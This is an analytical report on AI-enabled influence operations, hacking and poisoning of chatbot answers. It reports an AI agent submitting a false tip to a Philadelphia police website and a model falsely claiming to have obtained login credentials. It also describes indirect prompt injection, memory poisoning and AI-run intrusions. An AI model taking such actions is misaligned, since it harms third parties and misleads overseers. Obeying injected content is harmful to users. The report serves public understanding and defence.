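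OpenAI's more recent cases vary much more. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports a Category One rating for a Chinese campaign against American data centres. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, and puts it at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

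OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two further operations. In one, Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under invented bylines. The other, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, was a Russian campaign in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has disrupted that reached Category Five.

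Dark Clark owed little of its reach to AI-written posts. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, in which they had an obvious motive to exaggerate their success. A fake research centre employed people in Latin America who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the centre published was their own research. The operators also tricked schools into holding events that they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

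Google's latest threat report, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), came out in November. The main findings described in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) are about hacking. AI models now carry out several stages of an attack, with at least one human operator involved. This is indirect evidence about swarms, since it shows that agents can sustain a long hostile project but doesn't show that they can win an audience.

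### How close the cases come to a swarm

The nearest match among Anthropic's cases is an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory, which could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then impersonated him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise AI was involved. But a committee approved some of the operation's work, so human supervision was far from minimal.

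The best-documented candidates for a swarm ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel assigned hundreds of agents to open fake accounts and fill them with political posts. A longer reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that the agents handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating their messages. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and gained nearly 80,000 followers.

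This account relies largely on unnamed officials and researchers, who called the campaigns crude. It doesn't establish whether the personas remembered earlier conversations or changed their approach in response to readers. If they did, the campaigns were early swarms; otherwise, the campaigns were highly automated networks of fake accounts.

In the table, "unclear" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the point.

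| Operation | Lasting identities with memory | Common goal, varied content | Real-time adaptation | Little supervision | Several platforms | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites | Names only | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Accounts only | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Two |
| Central African radio | No | No | No | No | Yes | Four |
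| Iranian opposition agent | Yes | Yes | In conversations | Partly | Yes | Two |
| Iranian state accounts | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No published rating |
| Dark Clark | One main persona | No | No | No | Yes | Five |

The operations that spread furthest were the least like swarms. Dark Clark and the Central African station relied on human staff, real institutions and established media, and used AI for office work or writing. This supports DiResta's view in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. These cases don't show that swarms will stay ineffective, because the most autonomous campaigns date only from this year and nobody has published a measurement of their effect on opinion.

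### Looking for coordination instead of falsehood

Fact-checking can't expose a false consensus if each message in it is true or an opinion. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. On 11 September 2025, for example, sites in the French network published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Separate newsrooms would hardly ever do this by chance, so an investigator can infer a common source. Investigators, platforms and governments don't have to decide whether the articles are true.

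Genuine movements also coordinate, which makes them hard to distinguish from coordinated AI agents. Union members post at the same hour because an organiser asked them to, and share a slogan or a template letter. Protests also start suddenly. A detector that looks only for similarity and timing will flag many of these people. Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many people if genuine accounts far outnumber fake ones.

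On a social network with a million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to a swarm, a detector that catches 90% of the swarm and wrongly flags 1% of real users will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real people. The errors will fall mainly on people who organise. They may also fall on speakers of languages in which the detector has had little training data, a risk that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn about.

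Governments could exploit such mistakes, or claim that their critics are bots. Schroeder and colleagues worry that officials might turn badly designed detection rules against particular platforms, and that false accusations could discredit real users. The public can also mistake real users for bots. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that bots supporting the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. Some of the supposed bots may have been operating from elsewhere, but others were probably real supporters.

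Schroeder and colleagues propose public audits of detectors, access for independent researchers, and prompt disclosure when a platform flags an account, along with a way to correct mistakes. They also suggest optional labels that show how likely a post is to come from a swarm and let each user decide whether to hide it. A label does less damage than a ban when the detector is wrong, though a wrongly labelled protester still loses credibility.

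Investigators are less likely to mistake a real movement for a fake one if they look for evidence of shared control rather than shared opinions. Anthropic connected the 70 fake news sites because they ran on one hosting set-up tied to a single operator's account. Members of a farmers' union may all use the same slogan, but they don't all publish through one person's server. But outsiders rarely have access to hosting and account records. When an operator runs a downloaded model on private hardware, no AI developer has them either, and the platforms must rely on what the accounts do in public.

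## Cyberattacks meant to change what people believe

A cyber-enabled information attack uses unauthorised access to systems, accounts or data to change what people believe. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI caught had to build an audience and a reputation from nothing, and few managed it. An attacker who breaks into a newsroom, a mailbox or a public register can instead exploit trust that already exists.

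### Spying, sabotage, propaganda and leaks

Much hostile activity meets only part of that definition. Anthropic found a Russian group using Claude to steal mail and documents from government bodies and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. This was espionage, because the group wanted the information for itself. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes an attack in May 2026 that made an Israeli industrial refrigeration system fail, which was sabotage. The report also covers a series of AI-made videos in which Lego figures act out anti-American stories. These are propaganda, because they aim to change opinions but don't depend on breaking into any system.

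Theft is harder to classify because spies and leakers steal in the same way. In 2016 two Russian hacking groups were inside the network of the US Democratic National Committee. One, often called Midnight Blizzard, kept what it stole. The other belonged to Russian military intelligence, which had the stolen emails published. Nobody could have told from the thefts alone which would end in a leak. Anthropic says the group it caught this year is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard.

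The definition depends on the attacker's purpose, so a theft is part of an information attack if the thief already plans to publish what is stolen. If spies steal files for their own use and their government decides a year later to leak them, the theft was espionage and only the leak is an information attack. An AI developer that notices a theft in progress will seldom know the thief's plan, but it can reasonably treat the theft of a political party's email as a possible first step towards a leak.

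A leak of genuine documents can also tell voters something true and important, however the leaker got them. Leaks harm people's beliefs when the documents are forged or the selection is misleading, as with the chatbot that gave only the arguments in favour of a railway.

### Leaking stolen documents

The 2016 leak is the best-known case. WikiLeaks published almost 20,000 Democratic National Committee emails three days before the party's convention. In October it began publishing the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, within an hour after the release of a damaging recording of Donald Trump. In 2018 the United States charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the operation.

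A single person can now do a large part of this work. Anthropic found that one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, think tanks, media and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen data included records on party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which gave people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built an anonymously hosted search engine where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The search engine was probably meant more to intimidate people than to persuade anyone, and Anthropic mentions no forgeries.

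AI speeds up the break-in and the sorting of stolen files. The Russian espionage group had AI extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which would once have needed a team of analysts. People still choose the victim, decide which documents will do damage and set the release date. They also need someone with an audience to publish the material. In 2024 several large American newsrooms declined to publish files that Iranian hackers had stolen from Trump's campaign.

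### Speaking through a hijacked account or broadcast

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. Some of the selling probably came from trading programs that read the news automatically, so the fall isn't a reliable measure of what people believed.

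AI makes it easier to gain access to an account and to write in its owner's style. The French-speaking hacktivist also compromised a media outlet and searched for its editorial staff's login details, which an attacker would need to publish a false news alert. Anthropic doesn't report that the hacktivist published anything in the outlet's name.

The message and its timing matter more with a hijacked channel than with a leak, because the channel's owner usually regains control quickly and the trick is hard to repeat. In March 2022, hackers put a false call to surrender on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, on the same day that the crude Zelensky deepfake appeared. Zelensky soon answered with a video of his own, which a head of state can do more easily than a local mayor.

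### Impersonating someone the target trusts

According to Anthropic, the exiled Iranian opposition movement whose AI agent posed as a real activist also used the impersonation accounts to send an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the accounts' conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

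Anthropic describes the activist's account as "cloned", which does not make clear whether anyone broke into the real one. If the operators copied only posts they were entitled to read, they impersonated the activist without the unauthorised access that the definition requires. The operators deceived the contacts either way, so a framework that covers this harm only after a break-in would miss much of it.

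The Russian espionage group took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations, access that the attackers in the Iranian case may have lacked. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. With that access, an impersonator could write from the real account and imitate how its owner talks to each friend. Anthropic describes the group copying conversations but not impersonating anyone, so the operation remained espionage.

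When hackers impersonate someone, the false belief is usually a means of gaining access, not the goal. Recorded Future reports that someone used an AI-generated voice to pose to an Iranian activist as a senior executive of Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government. Another campaign sent spreadsheets that purported to list protesters killed in the crackdown of early 2026. The data was fabricated, and opening the files infected the reader's computer. A reader might also go on believing the invented list.

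AI now does the most laborious part of impersonation, which is learning someone's style and keeping up many conversations in it. People still decide whom to impersonate, whom to target, and what to make the target believe.

### Altering records that others rely on

During Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, hackers prepared a false results page for the election commission's website. It showed Dmytro Yarosh, a far-right candidate, winning with 37% of the vote, when he had actually received less than 1%. Ukrainian officials caught it quickly, but Russia's Channel One broadcast the false figures that evening. The hackers hadn't touched the paper ballots, so Ukraine could prove the true result.

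A change may be much harder to find where no paper copy exists. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add tumours to CT scans or remove them, and the altered scans nearly always fooled three radiologists who had not been warned of the tampering. The demonstration put no real patients at risk, but it shows how image generation could extend this kind of attack from text and numbers to the medical images doctors use to decide on treatment.

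In two of Anthropic's cases, attackers gained some of the access needed to falsify records, though neither case involved changing a record to mislead its readers. A group of Chinese-speaking operators reached a retail company's production systems and showed that they could modify them. The French-speaking hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups, apparently to get back in after a repair, but an organisation would also use backups to prove what a record previously contained.

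AI helps an intruder make sense of an unfamiliar database quickly. But the intruder still has to know which entry matters, who will consult it and what other records would contradict it, and for now that knowledge of the institution mostly comes from people. Published cases are rare, but that is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because altering a record, unlike leaking one, works best if nobody notices.

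### How much of an intrusion AI can run

In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls it the first publicly documented state campaign in which a leading AI model ran most of the intrusion. Anthropic estimated at the time that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

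Anthropic reported that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One criminal group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic adds that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. It also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

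Other observers also see familiar attacks happening faster. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Recorded Future reaches a similar conclusion about Iran, whose hackers were leaking stolen documents before they had AI. It cites an analysis of the infected spreadsheets by the security firm HarfangLab, which found that AI hadn't made up for the attackers' hasty work and lack of deep technical understanding.

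Real cases show what attackers have tried, which may be well short of what the best models can do. None of the intrusions in Anthropic's September report used the company's strongest models. Controlled tests are a better guide to what the best models can do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

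The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that security specialists helped build it over five months.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
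|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, and both Astra models carried out original security research, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test conditions. The institute switched off the safeguards that apply in public use. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. It had automated defences, but no security team was watching and responding.

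These conditions make the result a poor guide to an attack on a large bank, whose security staff might notice and stop the intruder. They are more realistic for a local newspaper, a small political party or a town hall, which may have nobody monitoring its systems at night. The price matters most for such targets, because few people would have hired a team of hackers to plant one false story in a county newspaper. Anthropic points out that cheaper attacks make marginal targets worthwhile.

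### From access to belief

The simulated network contained no readers, voters or officials to mislead. Passing this test therefore shows that a model can break into a network, but not that it can pick the email that will cause a scandal, write a convincing false entry or choose the right moment to release either.

Evidence on whether such attacks change beliefs is mixed and comes mostly from older cases. The false White House alert moved share prices for minutes. The 2016 leak had consequences, including the resignation of the Democratic Party's chair, but its effect on votes remains disputed. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues that news coverage of the stolen emails probably helped Trump win. Her case is plausible because the coverage was heavy and the margin in the decisive states was under 80,000 votes. It can't be conclusive, because there is no comparison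 group of voters who never heard about the emails.

In France, someone released about nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the 2017 presidential run-off. Macron won with 66% of the vote. The electoral commission had asked the media not to report the contents, and a legal ban on campaigning had begun within hours of the release. The leak's timing and the press's restraint may therefore explain the result better than any limit on the power of leaks.

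AI has made the break-in easier but has done little to solve these later problems. That should lead to more attempts. Whether they mislead more people depends on editors, platforms and how quickly the victim can reply.

### Why mixed leaks are hard to rebut

A leak that mixes genuine stolen documents with forgeries is the hardest to answer. The victim can deny a leak that is entirely forged, and can at least explain the context of one that is entirely genuine without first establishing what is real. When the two are mixed, a blanket denial loses credibility as soon as anyone confirms one genuine email. Denying one document seems to concede that the rest are real, and the victim may need hours or days to check thousands of files.

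The surest way to prove that someone altered a document is to compare it with the original, which the victim may have good reasons to keep private. In 2016 hackers stole the email of David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Kremlin. A pro-Russian group then published a report from his mailbox, altered to make him appear to be paying for a wide range of articles against the Russian government. Russian state media presented it as evidence of an American plot. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, could identify the changes because Satter gave it the original.

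Spot checks by journalists offer limited protection against forgeries in a leak. Suppose a leak contains 1,000 documents, five of which are forged. A reporter who verifies ten at random has a 95% chance of missing every forgery, and may then vouch for the whole collection. The forgeries will all be damaging, since the forger has no reason to add dull ones. If only five of the genuine documents are equally damaging, half of the damaging documents are forged, even though 99.5% of the collection is real. Reporters should therefore verify each document they intend to quote, however many others have passed.

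Generative AI makes the forgeries easier to produce, and stolen material makes them more convincing, because a mailbox supplies the names, dates, private jokes and layout that a forger would otherwise have to guess. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used original design files to forge communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. AI may also help to hide the leaker. Recorded Future warns that automation can erase the habits by which investigators recognise a hacking group. Readers who don't know who leaked a document can't take the leaker's motives into account.

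Doubt about whether leaked files are real can also protect people who deserve exposure. In 2016 Clinton's allies suggested that some of Podesta's emails might be doctored, though nobody found one that was. Macron's staff said they had fed the hackers false information before the leak. This may have wasted the hackers' time but also made it harder for outsiders to tell which files were real.

Many mail servers give each email a cryptographic signature that anyone can use later to check whether the email was altered. Journalists used these signatures to confirm that some of Podesta's emails were unaltered. A report or spreadsheet taken from someone's computer usually has no such signature, so a careful forger would alter one of those instead.

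## False information delivered by AI assistants and agents

Forged documents and fake websites can now reach people indirectly, through AI assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot about a scandal, or reads the AI summary above their search results, gets a single answer that combines many sources, both reliable and unreliable. Answer poisoning means planting material so that assistants repeat it as fact. Assistants also state falsehoods that nobody planted, and agents can enter these falsehoods in official records.

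### How a falsehood gets into an answer

A language model learns from text, much of it from the web, and picks up false claims along with true ones. Some of the false claims are honest mistakes, while others come from people who hope that developers will train on their pages. Users can rarely tell when a chatbot is repeating such a claim. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, points out in The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) that a chatbot repeating what it learned in training doesn't cite a source that users could check.

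Most assistants can also search the web and summarise what they find. A planted page or a reporter's honest mistake can then change an answer within hours, before a developer trains a new model. Search usually gives the user links to check, but the linked pages don't always support the answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the linked pages failed to support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

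*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document. An assistant that opens it may obey the commands as though they came from its user. If an attacker plants false data instead, the assistant does its normal job but with bad information. Kim and colleagues also warn that attackers can put false knowledge into an agent's memory, where it could affect later conversations.

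A model can also generate false information without any attacker, so removing planted pages from the web won't prevent this. The model generates text that is plausible given what came before, and when it lacks a fact, a made-up date or quotation can be as plausible as the real one.

### The Talarico video

Early voting in Texas began on 19 October 2026. The next day, an account on X posted a video in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate and a former teacher, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. The account used the name of a real former pupil, and Talarico had taught at the school at the time, so a viewer who checked those details would have found that they matched.

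More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. By the next morning the claim had reached AI assistants. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

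On the same day, 21 October, the real former pupil said in a phone interview for Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly. He thought someone had made the video from pictures on his Facebook account. Lead Stories also searched two news services for the accusation and found no report from an established outlet. An online detector rated the clips more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, but the man's denial is much stronger evidence because detectors often fail on new generators.

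MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that copies of the video were still online a week after the account was suspended, some with hundreds of shares. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, thinks the video probably came from Storm-1516, a Russian network, because accounts that shared the recent material had also shared the network's earlier videos. In 2024, the network spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

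Answering NewsGuard's question truthfully was awkward because a video had accused Talarico. Even before anyone debunked the video, an assistant could have accurately said that an unverified account had posted the accusation the day before and that no news organisation had confirmed it.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible. But nobody has published how many people asked an assistant about Talarico and got the false answer, so there is no evidence yet that this audience was larger than the video's. Brandt also says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

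### Think-tank reports written for chatbots

Whoever designed the Hanover Institute for Public Policy seems to have had chatbots in mind. Politico first reported on it in August 2026, in an investigation that Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* summarises. The institute's website looks like an American think tank's, but it lists no address or staff names, and the institute apparently doesn't exist as a legal entity. Piro, a New York media company, set up the site for the Israeli government's advertising agency.

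The Guardian counted 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, that the site published between 6 and 14 August. All but one of the headlines open with a question that a user might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The site also had the kind of file that gives AI systems a description of a site's contents and instructions for reading it. Piro advertises "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". In Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), a NewsGuard analyst says that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which these reports have. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that a detection tool classified three of the articles as entirely AI-written except for their bibliographies.

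The reports mislead mainly through selection and framing. The Guardian found that 20 of them state that no court has reached a verdict on the accusation in question. The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens with this point. It is true, but international courts take years to reach a verdict whether or not anyone has committed a crime, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way. The reports also cite a single study of antisemitic Facebook comments 454 times, including on pages about land registration.

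Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm publishes accurate, sourced facts and counters misinformation about Israel. Writing with chatbots in mind isn't wrong in itself, and the Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes American candidates doing it. As with the railway chatbot, the harm comes when users don't know whose position they are being given. Every Hanover page carries a foreign-agent notice at the bottom, but a chatbot that paraphrases a report may omit the notice.

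Tests of whether the reports changed any answers have given conflicting results. Piro's tests found that ChatGPT and other models drew on them. According to Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, Novara Media tried similar questions on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity and found no use of the reports, while the *Jerusalem Post* found that Perplexity relied heavily on them when asked whether Israel's army is the most moral. By late August, publicity had begun to hurt the site. When The Guardian asked for the institute's new research, ChatGPT linked to four reports but warned of controversy over who funds them.

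Influence through training data is slower and harder to check. Seven older sites from the same wider campaign, run by former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale's firm, appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. This makes the pages available for training but doesn't show that any developer kept them or that they changed an answer. *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that when Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of Parscale's sites, the answer cited none of them.

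### The Pravda network and data voids

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. It had about 150 sites when NewsGuard audited chatbots in early 2025, and Decode39 has since put the number at nearly 300. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims promoted by the network, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025). When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, six of the ten confirmed the ban, which never happened (Daily Declaration, 2025). Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes an earlier audit in which chatbots repeated false Russian stories 32% of the time, often citing fake local news sites as reliable sources.

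In 2025, researchers put known Kremlin claims to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. Some people had concluded that Russia was deliberately "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text. A competing explanation is that chatbots repeat such claims mainly in a data void, where hardly anyone else has written about the subject.

A void makes an assistant much more likely to read planted pages. Suppose an attacker plants 50 pages on a subject, and an assistant reads ten relevant pages chosen at random. If 5,000 reliable pages cover the subject, only about 1% of the relevant pages are planted, and the assistant will usually read none of them. If only five reliable pages exist, 91% are planted, and the assistant will read about nine of them. Real search engines try to rank better pages higher, but in the second case they can return at most five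 reliable pages.

The two explanations are compatible, because an attacker can create the void. When someone makes up a very specific claim, the only pages about it come from people promoting it until a fact-checker responds. The Talarico video had this advantage on its first day. But the explanations suggest different defences. If flooding is the main problem, developers should keep propaganda sites out of training data and search results. If voids are the main problem, assistants should tell users when they have found little reliable information, and fast fact-checks become especially valuable. There is some support for both explanations. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

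In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard ran a more informative test, because they compared AI tools with ordinary search engines. They took 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and left them completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries in search engines left claims completely unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did, though they still debunked most of the claims. Google's summaries did well overall, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk claims most of the time.

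Some answers mixed a falsehood with a useful warning. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation did not come until the sixth paragraph, where a reader in a hurry would have missed it.

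Google objected that the test questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to conclude that a quarter of everyday answers contain propaganda, but it applies less to deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the subject and can make a rare question common for a few days. The test also used only English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* which found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese, and that the same pattern holds for other countries with little media freedom.

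### An agent's false tip to the police

An AI agent that can fill in forms and send messages may put a mistake straight into someone else's records, whereas a chatbot's mistake goes first to the person who asked, who may notice it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

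Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during the company's tests and internal work.

According to Fortune and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a murder inquiry, a more convincing tip could send detectives after an innocent person in that time.

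Screening for malicious users would have missed this case, because there was no malicious user. The case is also hard to classify as either fabrication or error, since Anthropic describes such actions as unintended, but the police still received a false tip. Tip lines depend on most people not lying to the police without a reason, and an agent may produce a false tip without one. Kim and colleagues point out that risks grow as agents move from answering questions to looking things up, and then to editing files or running commands.

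### When AI systems learn from each other

False records can spread further when other AI systems read them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a March 2026 paper from Google, defines an epistemic AI agent as a system that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the information around it. An agent that reports news or decides what an archive keeps would count, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. Much of the paper concerns future systems, but it cites an estimate that AI already generates all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

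In one of the paper's examples, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's impending collapse. It reports the story as news, and other AI systems read the report and spread it further. An agent that later tries to check the story may then find the same kind of false agreement that a swarm produces, even though no operator coordinated it. The story could even come true if agents with access to trading accounts sold the company's shares.

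The paper proposes three conditions for trusting such agents:

1. Competence. An agent should be able to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and should keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. If it learns that there is a new pope, for instance, it should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's views.
2. Falsifiability. The agent should be able to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would prove its conclusion wrong.
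3. Good intellectual conduct. The agent should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge, and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

The paper adds that agents should serve people's long-term interest in understanding things, which may conflict with giving them a quick answer. It also calls for signed records of which agent produced what, and for "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of knowledge that people have checked.

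Falsifiability is the most useful of these conditions for now, because users can partly test it themselves. Google's AI Overview on Talarico plainly failed this test, since anyone who opened its citations would have found nothing about the accusation. But more explanation doesn't always help. The paper acknowledges that a model may produce its stated reasoning afterward to justify its answer, and that simply having an explanation can make people trust a system too much.

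Signed records would do more to counter the feedback loop. If every agent passed on a list of its sources, a later agent could detect that ten reports rested on a single post. However, a single agent that dropped the list would break the record, just as uploading a photograph can strip its metadata. Knowledge sanctuaries would help with settled science and history but not with a day-old accusation.

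### Assistants that correct false beliefs

Assistants can also correct falsehoods. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all the chatbots tested and Google's AI Overview corrected the false premise.

A chatbot can sometimes debunk a false claim better than a list of links can. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only source that had debunked a particular conspiracy theory, a Turkish one. He also finds that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there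 two months later.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that agents could become an "epistemic backstop", a role Rini gives to recordings. They might flag errors in political speech as people hear it, or help a patient question a doctor's advice. Such a backstop would depend on the quality of the agents' sources. Wack and colleagues found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers, so a chatbot that corrects a falsehood may be relying on a journalist's earlier investigation. Brandt warns that cuts to newsrooms and fact-checking could make data voids worse.

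## What AI developers' safety frameworks cover

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and most companies that build them publish a frontier safety framework. This is a risk-management framework for the few harms the company considers most severe, usually involving weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

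### From a threat scenario to a release decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets out the usual process in detail. The process can be illustrated with a hypothetical case in which criminals run thousands of copies of a chatbot that befriend retired people online and talk them into moving their savings into a fake fund.

Google first identifies the minimum abilities a model would need for such a scheme to cause severe harm. These abilities define a capability threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. Here the threshold might be the ability to get a typical saver to move a large sum after a few weeks of conversation.

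Before the first release of a new frontier model, Google tests for these abilities with "early warning evaluations". Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time it would have in real use. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which is set a little below the capability threshold so that a model doesn't cross the capability threshold between assessments. A later version of the model needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

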